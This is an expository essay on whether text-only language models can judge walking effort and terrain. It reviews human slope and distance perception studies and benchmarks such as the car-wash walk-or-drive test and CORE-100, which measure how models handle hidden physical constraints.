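Suppose a chairlift would save a walker two and a half hours of climbing, worth about $20 at $7.92 an hour. A tired walker might pay much more to avoid the climb, and a keen one would refuse a free ride because they came to climb. The experiment could test effort if it replaced the minutes with distances, climbs and loads. The model would then have to estimate how much effort each option takes before comparing the prices.

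### A test that would settle the matter

A good test would start with several hundred measured walks. Researchers would record each route by GPS, note the walkers' fitness and loads, ask them how hard each part felt, and measure the energy used by at least some of them. Many of the walks should be on obscure paths, and all should take place after the models were trained, so that the training data could not include accounts of them.

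Each walk would appear in three versions. The first would state the distance, climb, surface, load and type of walker. The second would name only the start and the summit. The third would name the same places and let the model use a map. If a model did well with stated figures but badly with names, it would lack geographic knowledge. If it did badly even with the figures, it would lack a usable way to estimate effort from terrain.

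Accuracy alone would not be enough, since a model can match Naismith's rule by reciting it. The test should therefore include pairs of walks for which the simple rules give the wrong comparison:

- 6 km downhill at 15% and 6 km on the flat, where the descent takes longer but uses less energy.
- A climb of 900 m over 3 km and the same climb over 6 km, where the steeper path uses slightly less energy.
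- A level path across a steep hillside and a level path through a meadow.
- The same climb with a pack of 10 kg and with one of 20 kg, where the extra cost more than doubles.

Researchers would ask about time, energy and exertion separately, because a model with only a general idea of "hard" and "easy" walks would rank walks the same way on all three. They would also change one fact at a time, such as the climb or whether a child comes along, and check whether the estimate moves in the right direction by about the right amount.

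The wording of the question should vary too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) includes two useful ways to ask for an estimate. The model can start from a similar quantity it is confident about and adjust it by a ratio, or it can find a lower and an upper limit and take the square root of their product. For the hill walk, the time on the flat gives a lower limit of 2.4 hours. With an upper limit of 6 hours, the estimate is √(2.4 × 6) ≈ 3.8 hours. If a model gave two hours by one method and six by the other, neither answer would be much use for planning.

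Finally, researchers should compare the models' errors with those of the rules and of experienced walkers who get the same information. Naismith's rule has an average error of around 15% on whole routes, which is a reasonable minimum standard. If a text-only model met that standard on new walks and also got the pairs right, premise 2 would be false for time and energy. Researchers could then test whether the model uses an internal representation of slope by changing that representation and checking whether its estimates of time, energy and exertion all change as they should.

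## How people judge distance, steepness and effort

Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge hills and distances, and have found that people often judge them poorly. People walk up hills without much trouble, but they are bad at saying how steep the hills are. Premise 2 is that knowledge of terrain, distance and physical effort needs perception or a body. People have both, so these poor judgments are surprising if the premise is true.

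### How steep a hill looks

Proffitt, Bhalla and colleagues (1995), in *Perceiving geographical slant*, had people judge the steepness of hills outdoors and in a computer simulation. Participants stated the angle in words, adjusted a picture of the hill's cross-section to match, and tilted a board with a hand they couldn't see. They greatly overestimated the slope in words and with the picture, but not with the board.

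People greatly overestimate how steep hills are. They typically see a 5° hill as 20°, and a hill that looks like 30° may be only 8° (Dean, Oh and colleagues, 2016, *Do Individual Differences and Aging Effects in the Estimation of Geographical Slant*). The climb on the hill walk averages 15%, or 8.5°, so a walker at the bottom might well judge it to be about 30°. At that angle, a 6 km path would climb 3,000 m instead of 900 m. Slopes also look steeper from further away, so the top of a climb can look steeper from the car park than from close up.

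Proffitt and colleagues suggest that the exaggeration is useful because it makes people more sensitive to differences among the gentle slopes they walk on. According to Dean and colleagues' figures, a real difference of 3° between two hills looks like a difference of 10°.

Researchers dispute whether the hand senses slope accurately. In *Choosing efficient actions* (Linkenauger, Weser and Proffitt, 2019), 26 students judging a real 26° hill set the picture to 48° on average and the unseen board to 25°. The board result suggests that the hand is accurate, but Dean and colleagues say most of the evidence now suggests that it exaggerates as much as the eye. They attribute accurate board settings partly to measurement problems, such as the participant's posture and the board's starting angle. In their own study of a 9° path, people who gave high estimates by one method also tended to give high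 estimates by the others, including a measurement of the hand itself. This suggests that all the methods draw on one exaggerated impression.

People overestimate slopes partly because they overestimate how far up they are looking. Someone at the foot of a hill can work out its slope by adding two angles: how far up they are looking, and the angle between their line of sight and the ground it meets. In an experiment reported in *Things are looking (farther) up*, people overestimated the first angle by about half, so a gaze of 30° felt like 45°. If a walker looks up by 5° at an 8.5° hill, the second angle is 3.5°. Overestimating the gaze by half raises the total only to 11°, so most of the error must come from misjudging the second angle.

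### Do tired people see steeper hills?

A very different explanation links perceived steepness to effort. Bhalla and Proffitt (1999) reported that hills look steeper to people who are tired, unfit, elderly or carrying a heavy backpack. According to the economy-of-action hypothesis, people see the world scaled to what their bodies can do. MacIntyre, Braithwaite and colleagues (2022), in *Does who I am and what I feel determine what I see*, describe this kind of perception as a "biological ruler". On this view, a hill that would take a walker a lot of energy to climb looks steeper, which discourages the walker from starting up it.

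If this were right, it would support premise 2. A person's body would affect how the terrain looks to them before they take a step, and a system without a body would lack something that every walker has.

Other experiments seemed to support the hypothesis. *Direct evidence for the economy of action* (Schnall, Zadra and Proffitt, 2010) reports two in which people who had drunk glucose judged a hill to be less steep than people who had drunk a calorie-free sweetener. The comparison is clever because the drinks differ in the energy they supply, which is less obvious to participants than the weight of a backpack.

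The age experiment shows that such results can be hard to interpret. Bhalla and Proffitt had 32 people with an average age of 73 judge four hills each, ranging from 2° to 29°. They compared the answers with those of 300 younger people from an earlier study, who had judged one hill each. Dean and colleagues point out that the older group gave relatively high estimates only for a couple of very steep hills, which the younger group had not judged. On hills of 4° to 10°, the older group's estimates were lower and more accurate than the younger group's. Bhalla and Proffitt had also asked the older people beforehand how hard the hill would be for someone of their age, which may have influenced their answers.

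Dean and colleagues' study of the 9° path, with 106 adults, also found lower estimates among older people. Among those who reported no relevant experience, such as skiing or measuring a slope, estimates fell by about 2° per decade of age. People with some such experience gave estimates about 5° lower than the others. The researchers think people learn over the years that hills are less steep than they look, and correct for it.

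People with a higher body mass index gave higher estimates, which seemed to fit the hypothesis, but the effect disappeared when the researchers left out seven participants with obesity. In the whole sample, the estimates of six women with obesity averaged 38°, and those of three men with obesity averaged 19°. Dean and colleagues suggest that self-consciousness about weight affected the women's answers. Nine people are too few to establish that, but if the effort of climbing changed how steep the hill looked, it should have affected the men's estimates too.

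### Guessing what the backpack is for

Someone who has to put on a heavy backpack and then estimate a slope will probably wonder why. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal the result the experimenter expects. In *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort*, researchers described a backpack experiment on distance to 14 students. Nine correctly said that the backpack was supposed to make distances seem longer, and the other five expected an effect but didn't say in which direction.

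Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, tested whether such guesses explain the results. They told some participants that the backpack held equipment for recording muscle activity. Those who believed this gave the same slope estimates as people without a backpack. The highest estimates came from participants who were not told this, guessed that the backpack was meant to affect their judgement, and said they thought it had. Durgin and colleagues conclude that the backpack changes the slope people report because of the social situation, and that its weight does not change how steep the hill looks.

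The glucose experiments face a similar objection. Durgin and others repeated one of them on a large outdoor hill in 2012 and concluded that the estimates may have changed mainly because people had to wear a heavy backpack while judging the hill. In a further experiment, people who drank a placebo but believed it contained calories judged a hill less steep than people who unknowingly had the real drink. This result is hard to explain if the sugar itself changes what people see.

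One reply from supporters of economy of action is that the cover story created its own problem. *Task Construal Influences Estimations of the Environment* (Keric and Sebanz, 2021) mentions that the backpack in Durgin and colleagues' experiment made a noise, which may have drawn attention to it and interfered with the normal effect. Another reply is that people often discount a feeling once they have an explanation for it, so an effect that disappears after a cover story may have been real. This second reply concedes a lot, because if an explanation can remove the effect, the effect is probably on people's judgement about the hill and not on how it looks.

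A third reply comes from an experiment that didn't use a backpack. In *Influence of Perceptual-Motor Calibration on the Perception of Geographical Slope*, Linkenauger and Readman (2020) had 15 people walk on a treadmill at 1.5 km/h while a headset showed them moving through a virtual landscape. The scenery passed at 1 m/s in one condition and 7 m/s in the other. People who see slow scenery should learn that walking takes a lot of effort for little progress. The participants then judged slopes that ranged from 0° to 40° and averaged 20°. Their estimates averaged 33.6° after the slow scenery and 30.4° after the fast scenery, and the difference was greater for steep slopes.

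The researchers argue that participants were unlikely to guess the purpose, and that a reporting bias would have raised all the estimates by the same amount. The first argument is fairly good, but the second is weak because somebody who exaggerates by 10% adds more degrees to a steep slope than to a gentle one. The "slow" scenery moved more than twice as fast as the participants walked, so neither condition resembled normal effort. The result is worth repeating with more people, but a difference of 3° is small compared with an overestimate of more than 10° in both conditions.

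*How “Paternalistic” Is Spatial Perception?* also raises a theoretical objection, arguing that a heavy backpack doesn't and couldn't make hills look steeper. It calls the opposing view paternalistic because it implies that the visual system misleads people for their own good. Such deception seems unnecessary, since walkers can feel the pack's weight and take it into account without the hill looking steeper.

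### Backpacks and distance

Keric and Sebanz tried to avoid the problems with earlier cover stories by using less distracting ones. In their third experiment, people estimated the distance to a cone 1 to 14 m away and then walked to it, once with an empty backpack and once with a pack weighing about a fifth of their body weight. The cover story was that the study was about preferred walking speeds. Participants walked more slowly with the heavy pack and said walking took more effort, but their distance estimates did not change.

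In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave no cover story, and the participants stayed where they were after giving their estimates. This time the heavy backpack raised the estimates, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Nineteen of the 20 participants had guessed the backpack's purpose. The other said they had answered at random to finish sooner, and put the cones 167 m away on average.

This is good evidence that demand can produce the effect, but it does not isolate the cause, because the two experiments differed both in the cover story and in whether people walked to the cone. Keric and Sebanz think the walking made no difference, since estimates did not improve during the earlier experiments. Each experiment had only about 20 participants. A heavy pack also may not matter much to someone who has at most 14 m to walk, but it could matter over a kilometre of uphill path.

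MacIntyre and colleagues reviewed the field up to August 2021 and found 68 experiments, with 3,195 participants, on how the state of the body affects judgements of distance and slope. Results for loads were mixed, and those for fitness and fatigue conflicted. Glucose and age consistently had the expected effects, in that people with lower physical capacity judged distances to be longer and hills steeper. But all the experiments had a high risk of bias, so the reviewers say it is too early to conclude that any of the effects are changes in perception.

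The result for age shows why a consistent finding may not be enough, since it conflicts with the lower estimates that Dean and colleagues found among older people on a walkable hill. An earlier review found small to moderate effects of loads, tools and effort, and no sign that demand explained them. MacIntyre and colleagues reply that the review did not assess the quality of the experiments, so flaws in them could have hidden the influence of demand.

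The economy-of-action hypothesis therefore gives premise 2 only weak support. Bodily state may still affect how steep hills look, but the best-controlled backpack experiments found no such effect. The evidence is much stronger that everybody, including rested people without a pack, sees hills as much steeper than they are.

### How people know how far they have walked

People usually learn how long a path is by walking it. In a review of the research, Montello identified three possible sources of this knowledge: features along the way, travel time and effort. According to Seo, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Spatial Compression in Memory*, Montello found good evidence only for features. A route seems longer if it has more turns, junctions or buildings that people remember.

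The three sources are difficult to test separately because a longer route usually has more features and takes more time and effort. Using hills to vary effort doesn't separate them, since researchers have also counted uphill and downhill stretches as features. A climb could seem long because it is memorable, whether or not it was tiring. The evidence for effort is the weakest of the three. The obvious way to vary effort without changing the route is to add a load, but the results of load experiments are mixed and open to the objection about demand.

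Seo and colleagues studied how walking the same route many times affects people's estimates of its length. They asked students at a Korean university to estimate the lengths of two campus routes by marking a scale. Route A is 334 m long and passes buildings, benches and sports fields. Route B is 434 m long and has little beside it except trees. The table shows the average estimates in metres.

| | Route A (334 m) | Route B (434 m) |
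|---|---|---|
| Architecture students, first year | 499 | 571 |
| Architecture students, second year | 424 | 460 |
| Architecture students, fourth year | 358 | 426 |
| Other students, first year | 373 | 380 |
| Other students, second year | 341 | 361 |
| Other students, fourth year | 334 | 314 |

Every group overestimated the busy route relative to the quiet one. First-year students outside architecture judged the two to be almost equal, although the quiet route is 100 m longer. Estimates also fell with each year on campus. Seo and colleagues suggest that a familiar walk seems to take less time, so people judge the distance to be shorter.

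Familiarity shortened the route in memory even when this made the estimate worse. The architecture students' fourth-year estimates were close to the truth, but the other students' estimates of Route B began 13% too low and ended 28% too low. Each year group was made up of different students, so the study does not show that any individual's estimate changed. A similar study in Manchester found the opposite trend, with senior students judging streets to be longer. Seo and colleagues point out that participants in that study estimated a long route in short segments, which may have led them to recall more detail.

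### Straight-line distance and route distance

A detour can distort a person's sense of where a place is. Brunec, Javadi and colleagues (2017), in *Contracted time and expanded space*, had people deliver pizzas by car in a virtual town with one-way streets. Some routes led away from the pizzeria in an L shape, while others were U-shaped and ended quite near it after a long detour. The drivers then estimated the travel time and straight-line distance to each destination.

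In the second experiment, people overestimated the straight-line distance by a factor of 2 on L-shaped routes and 3 on U-shaped ones. The researchers compared destinations at the same straight-line distance from the start, so the longer drive on U-shaped routes evidently made those destinations seem further away. But people underestimated travel times, and more so on the U-shaped routes. For drives that took about 35 seconds, they estimated 29 seconds on L-shaped routes and 26 on U-shaped ones.

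The errors in time and distance went in opposite directions, but they should have gone in the same direction if people worked out both answers from one accurate internal map and a fixed idea of their speed. Individual distance estimates varied enormously, however. Pressing keys to drive through a virtual town also takes almost no physical effort, so the experiment is better evidence about the shape of routes than about walking.

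People can still distinguish the two kinds of distance to some extent. Brunec and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which one region's activity followed the straight-line distance to a goal and another's followed the distance along the path. In a study by Ottink, de Haas and Doeller (2025), *Integration of Euclidean and path distances in hippocampal maps*, 32 participants learned where eight objects were in a virtual city with three roadblocks, and gave both the straight-line and the path distance between each pair. The researchers then moved two of the roadblocks, which made some paths longer and others shorter but left the straight-line distances unchanged.

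The researchers also scanned participants' brains while they looked at pictures of the objects. In the hippocampus, the similarity between the activity patterns for two objects depended on how far apart the objects were, and seemed to reflect both kinds of distance. After the roadblocks moved, the patterns changed to match the new path distances in people who tended to navigate by remembered turns, but the researchers found no such change in people who tended to navigate by the layout of places. So at least in this part of the brain, a person's map may mix layout with route experience, and may not update when a path closes.

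This makes people look more like the language models tested on distances to Los Angeles airport. Chu and colleagues suspected that their models had confused driving distance with straight-line distance. People in the pizza experiment may have let the length of the drive influence their answers about straight-line distance. The two errors may have different causes, but neither shows that the person or model knows nothing about the layout.

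### Choosing a line up a steep hill

Walkers can choose a good route up a hill without stating its slope in degrees. Gaining height takes the least energy on a slope of about 14° (25%), so the best route up a steeper hill is a zigzag that climbs at that slope. Linkenauger and colleagues tested whether people choose this route.

Researchers asked 26 students on a 26° hill to pick the line that would leave them with the most energy at the top. Each student set a line by directing an experimenter left or right, then walked it and could change it if it felt too steep or too shallow. The best line ran 57° from straight uphill and climbed at about 14°. On average, the students chose lines 34° to 37° from straight uphill, which climbed at about 21°.

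Linkenauger and colleagues conclude that people are not very sensitive to how much energy a path takes and prefer straighter paths. But the students' mistake would have wasted little energy. By the treadmill figures from Minetti and colleagues, climbing at 21° takes only about 2% to 4% more energy for the same gain in height than climbing at the best angle. The same students had estimated the hill's slope at 48°, almost twice its true value, so their choice of path was much better than their estimate, at least in terms of energy.

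The students who judged the hill steeper also chose paths that slanted more to the further of two targets, though there was no clear relation for the nearer one. How steep a hill looks may affect which path people choose. Fitness could also affect both the judgment and the choice, or people may judge a hill differently once they have decided how to climb it.

A second group of 22 students chose between paths on virtual hills before and after five minutes on a treadmill, where the slope rose to almost 22°. On hills steeper than 15°, they chose the more economical path 53% of the time before the treadmill and 75% after. On gentler hills, where going straight up is best, that share fell from 77% to 57%. After learning on the treadmill that steep climbs are hard, the students zigzagged more even on hills where it wasn't worth it. Some may also have guessed that the researchers wanted more zigzags.

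### What a body adds

Having a body gives people a stable connection between how things look and what happens when they move, but evidently not accurate figures for slope or distance. Durgin, Ruff and Russell (2012), in *Constant Enough*, argue that distorted perception can work well as long as people can predict how their perceptions will change as they act. Someone who sees every 8° hill as 30° has climbed many hills that looked like 30° and remembers roughly how tiring they were. The error causes problems only when they have to tell someone else the angle or enter it into a formula.

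Walkers also get feedback from their bodies during the walk. By Tobler's function, the 6 km climb should take about two hours, or 20 minutes per kilometre. If the first kilometre takes 25 minutes and the rest is similar, the climb will take two and a half hours. A walker notices the slower pace, along with sore knees and shortness of breath, and can turn back before the plan fails. Being able to adjust during the walk is probably more useful than having a slightly better estimate before setting out.

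But experience alone does not make people's estimates accurate. Keric and Sebanz's participants walked to cones at 14 different distances, twice each, and got no better at judging them. The students in Korea walked the same routes for years, and some became less accurate. Nobody told either group the correct distances. People probably need a measured figure to compare with their impression.

A model trained only on text gets no such signals from a body, and it has no experience of its own that links the look of a hill to the effort of climbing it. It can recalculate the arrival time if the walker or a watch gives it the 25 minutes, and it can also use a heart rate or a remark about a sore knee. But it depends on the walker or a device for this information, and walkers may not mention a pain they think is minor.

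So premise 2 is partly right about how a particular person feels on a given slope at a given moment. That information starts in the body, though words and instruments can convey some of it. Human judgements of slope don't support the premise, because calculating steepness from a map's contour lines is far more accurate than looking at the hill.

### Accuracy and likeness to people

Researchers can score a model's answers against measurements or against people's judgements, but for steepness these standards conflict. Given a photograph of an 8.5° path, a model that answered 30° would match human judgement but be badly wrong, because nearly everyone who looks at the hill overestimates its slope. Similarly, a model that put Reno north-east of San Diego would agree with most people but be wrong, since Reno is to the north-west.

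Several tests of language models measure how closely their answers match people's. Xu and colleagues, for example, compared models' ratings of words with people's ratings. This is reasonable for a question such as how much a word involves the legs, which has no answer apart from human experience. It would be a poor way to test knowledge of terrain, because a low correlation with people's slope estimates could mean either that the model knows less than people do or that it doesn't share their error.

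The backpack dispute is also a reason to be careful when interpreting human-like effects in models. If a model gives a steeper estimate when the question mentions a heavy backpack, that would not show that it perceives slope in terms of effort. Its training data may have included the economy-of-action hypothesis, or it may have inferred from the question that the backpack should matter, as most of the 14 students did from a description. It would be more useful to ask the model separately for the slope and the walking time, because the backpack should change only the time.

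For planning the hill walk, a model's estimates of distance, climb and time need to be accurate. Resemblance to human judgement matters when the model has to interpret what a walker says or predict how a hill will look to them. If someone writes from the path that the slope ahead is "about 45 degrees", a model that takes the number literally may advise them to turn back from an ordinary climb, while one that assumes everyone exaggerates may send them up a dangerous slope. The model should allow for overestimation, but check the contours or ask for more information before advising them.

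## Walk or drive to the car wash

A model can have the right distance and still give bad advice about the journey. In February 2026, a Mastodon user posting as Kévin told four chatbots about a plan to wash a car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

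The question includes the distance, so a model needs no map to answer it. It only has to consider that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. This is a hidden constraint, an unstated physical condition that determines the right answer. The question therefore tests whether a model uses this knowledge when making a decision, which is separate from whether it has the knowledge.

### 53 models and 10,000 people

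In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports a larger trial by Opper, a company that gives customers access to many developers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why. On a single try, 42 models chose walking and 11 chose driving. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 gave mixed answers, and 33 were never right.

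The usual reasons given for the wrong answer, walking, were that 50 m is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some of the right answers came with reasoning that was no better. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the first try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time. A model can evidently answer "drive" without considering where the car is.

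Opper also had the data company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% said drive. Over ten runs each, seven of the models scored higher than that and 46 scored lower. The scores aren't directly comparable, because a model that scores 70% changes its answer from run to run, whereas most of the people who said drive would presumably say it again. Some of the people who didn't say drive may have tapped a button without reading carefully. Both the human and model results come from Opper, which sells tools for adding context to prompts and recommends doing so as a remedy, so it has an interest in the failure looking serious.

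### From 10 metres to 100 kilometres

Counting right answers hides how strongly a model prefers one option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this preference in seven open models. They added "Final:" after the question and, without letting the model write anything, read off the probabilities it gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

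If a model gives "walk" a probability of 80% and "drive" 10%, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. A score of zero means the two are equally likely, and a negative score means "drive" is more likely.

For a car wash 100 m away, six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, meaning "walk" was about nine times as likely as "drive", to 13.8, meaning it was about a million times as likely. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave "drive" the higher probability in every wording, with an average score of −2.4.

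The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 m to 100 km. As a control, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near and driving if it is far. Driving to the car wash is right at any distance, so if the constraint governed a model's decision, its car-wash score would be negative at every step. The table shows each model's scores at 10 m, then the shortest distance at which it preferred driving, and then the average difference between its car-wash and coffee-shop scores.

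| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3 km | 500 m | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | never | 3 km | −2.0 |
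| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

In all seven models, the car-wash curve had the same shape as the coffee curve but was shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. Qwen3-32B preferred walking to the car wash even when it was a kilometre away. Li and colleagues conclude that the need to bring the car shifts the decision towards driving but does not determine it. They argue that GPT-OSS-120B gets the question right only because it has little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 m away, so a small shift is enough.

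The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a correlation doesn't measure how far a curve falls. A car-wash curve that fell only from −5.0 to −5.1 could correlate perfectly with a coffee curve that fell from 10 to −10, although the constraint would clearly determine that model's decision. For the six models that said walk, the switch in their preference from walking to driving as the distance grew is better evidence. GPT-OSS-120B never made that switch on the car wash, so the case against it is less certain. It did switch from walking at 10 m to driving at 100 m when the errand was to replace a flat tyre at a tyre shop. However, driving isn't clearly right there, and the researchers' own list of hidden constraints includes not driving on a flat tyre.

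The word "car" alone may also explain the shift, since it appears in the car-wash question but not in the coffee question and may make "drive" a more likely answer. A better control would be an errand at the car wash that doesn't require the car.

These scores also measure only a model's immediate answer. GPT-OSS-120B scored highest on them, but in Opper's test, where models gave their reasoning, it chose driving, the correct answer, in only one of ten runs. The distance and wording differed slightly between the tests.

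A hidden constraint that only shifts a model's answers can still lead to the right one if the shift is large. In another test, the hidden constraint was that a purchase was too big to carry home. The curves again resembled those of a control without the constraint, but four of six models gave the right answer at every distance from 50 m to 50 km. Smaller models did worse when the constraint was weight alone. Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B favored having the user move a 400 to 600 lb (about 180 to 270 kg) object by hand, whether this saved one minute or eight hours.

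### Taking the constraint away

Suppose the customer wants only to buy a gift card at the car wash. Walking is now the sensible choice. A model that still says "drive" may simply treat driving as the safe answer to any such question, in which case its right answer about washing the car is no evidence that it took the constraint into account. Li and colleagues therefore measure selectivity, which is how far a model's choice changes when the constraint is removed:

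S = P(constrained action | constraint present) − P(constrained action | constraint removed)

The constrained action is the one the constraint requires, which here is driving. A model that always answers "drive" for washing the car and "walk" for buying the gift card has a selectivity of 1. A model that gives the same answer for both errands scores 0, whether it always answers "drive" (1 − 1) or always answers "walk" (0 − 0).

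Ordinary accuracy, measured only on questions where the constraint applies, is the first term of the formula. Call it p₁, and call the second term p₀. Averaging the accuracy on both kinds of question gives (p₁ + 1 − p₀)/2, and ordinary accuracy exceeds this average by

½ [p₀ − (1 − p₁)]

The first term in the brackets is how often a model applies the constraint when it shouldn't, and the second is how often it fails to apply the constraint when it should. Accuracy alone makes a model look better than it is if it makes the first mistake more often than the second.

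The hill walk takes three to four hours, so a model should advise against setting off at two o'clock on a November afternoon but should usually say yes at the same time on a dry June afternoon. A model that always advises against going would get full marks on a test made up only of November afternoons, even though its advice would usually be wrong on dry June ones.

To measure selectivity, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a benchmark of 100 paired scenarios. The two versions of a scenario differ by a few words. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right action for each version. Ten models then answered each question seven times by choosing between two options.

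The table shows how often each model chose the constrained action. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios with a presence constraint, where an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.

| | Constraint present | Constraint removed | Selectivity | Presence constraint present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 85% |
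| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | not reported |

All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was, so their accuracy on questions where the constraint applies overstates how well they do overall. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all of those questions correctly but ranked only fourth in selectivity. GPT-5.4's accuracy falls from 92% on those questions to about 80% when questions without the constraint are included.

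The human score of 0.87 is probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep. DeepSeek V4 Pro's tiny lead over people therefore means little, and the small deficits of the next few models may mean little too. Selectivity also weights the two mistakes equally. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but arriving at the car wash on foot defeats the purpose of the trip. When asking whether a walk is dangerous, most people would accept some unnecessary warnings to avoid missing a necessary one.

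Models still miss the constraint most often in the presence scenarios. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. In the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a larger benchmark by the same researchers, 14 models averaged 61.5% on presence constraints and between 82% and 93% on four other kinds, such as a shop being closed. On 19 scenarios, each written in three versions with a strong, a medium or a weak cue, average accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the cue weakened. In the car-wash scenario, for instance, the strong cue was a distance of 50 m and the weak one was two miles. The constraint is the same in all three versions, so a model that acted on it consistently would do equally well on each.

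### Prompts that seem to solve the problem

Several people have looked for instructions that make models give the right answer. In the February study, Jo put the car-wash question, with a distance of 100 m, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six sets of instructions, 20 times each. The model never said to drive when it had no instructions or was given only the role of an expert adviser. Adding STAR, a job-interview template for setting out the Situation, Task, Action and Result, raised the success rate to 85%. Adding facts about the user instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised it to only 30%. Adding both raised it to 95%.

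Jo attributes the template's success to the Task line. In all 17 right answers, the model had written that the task was to get the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had described the task as getting the person there. Once the model has written the goal, the rest of its answer depends on it.

The gain did not carry over reliably to a longer prompt. In Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same template worked in 100 out of 100 runs on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when Jo placed it inside a real interview-coaching product's instructions, which are more than 60 lines long, the success rate was 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The instructions include "Lead with specifics", which encourages the model to answer first and reason afterwards. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", followed by reasoning that the car had to be at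 the car wash and a final recommendation to drive.

The template also failed on a different model. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, tested the small open model Qwen3-8B, which recommended walking in 85% of runs without instructions and in all 40 sampled runs with the template. Letting the model reason at length before answering hardly helped. Many of the reasoning runs had initially hit a length limit before reaching an answer, and most of the apparent improvement disappeared with a higher limit.

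None of Jo's experiments included a version where walking was right, so they can't show whether the template makes a model more selective or just more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues used paired questions to test three other instructions on four models: to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction improved selectivity by a statistically significant amount, and the gain was just 0.04.

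The instruction to list conditions improved GPT-5.4's results on one benchmark but not on another. On the Heuristic Override Benchmark, it raised the share of prompts that the model answered correctly in all ten runs from 66% to 75%. On the CORE-100 pairs, it lowered the model's selectivity by 0.04, because the model applied more constraints that weren't there. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent place or resource was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

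These results don't directly contradict Jo's, because Li and colleagues tested neither the STAR template nor Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of their four models were also already right more than 90% of the time when the constraint applied, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.4 had more room on presence constraints, where it scored 47% and made nearly all of its errors. But each instruction raised its accuracy across all 100 scenarios by only 0.4 percentage points, which amounts to about 2.5 points on the 16 presence scenarios even if the whole gain came from them. Running STAR on both the car-wash question and the gift-card question would show whether it does better. A model that writes down "buy a gift card" as its task should recommend walking.

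Paired tests need careful grading too. Li and colleagues removed the constraint from some questions and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. When the grading instructions still described the constraint, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With neutral instructions, it made no mistakes.

### Requests that cannot be carried out

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term salience bias for a model's tendency to work with prominent details, such as a distance, and overlook a condition the task depends on. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include plenty of numbers to calculate with. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon and lighting a lighter 50 m under water. The right response is to point out the problem instead of producing a plan.

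The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this for 54.8% of the requests, and eight models did it for less than 30%. Models failed more often when requests contained more irrelevant figures. These scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had handled too easily.

In many failures, the model mentioned the problem but went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of cases, and in another 27% it pointed out the problem and declined. Wu and colleagues took such failures from four models and asked again in other ways. When they asked only about the underlying fact, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the misleading request suppresses knowledge the models have.

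That conclusion holds for the cases they retested, but they chose only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem. The retest provides little evidence about the requests that models carried out without objection, which made up between 29% and 60% of the total, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues also found that adding one instruction, such as to check first whether a task is physically possible, greatly improved the scores of two models. But every request in the benchmark is impossible, so a model that simply objected to everything would also score better. The test needs matching requests that are possible, such as carrying water in an ordinary spoon.

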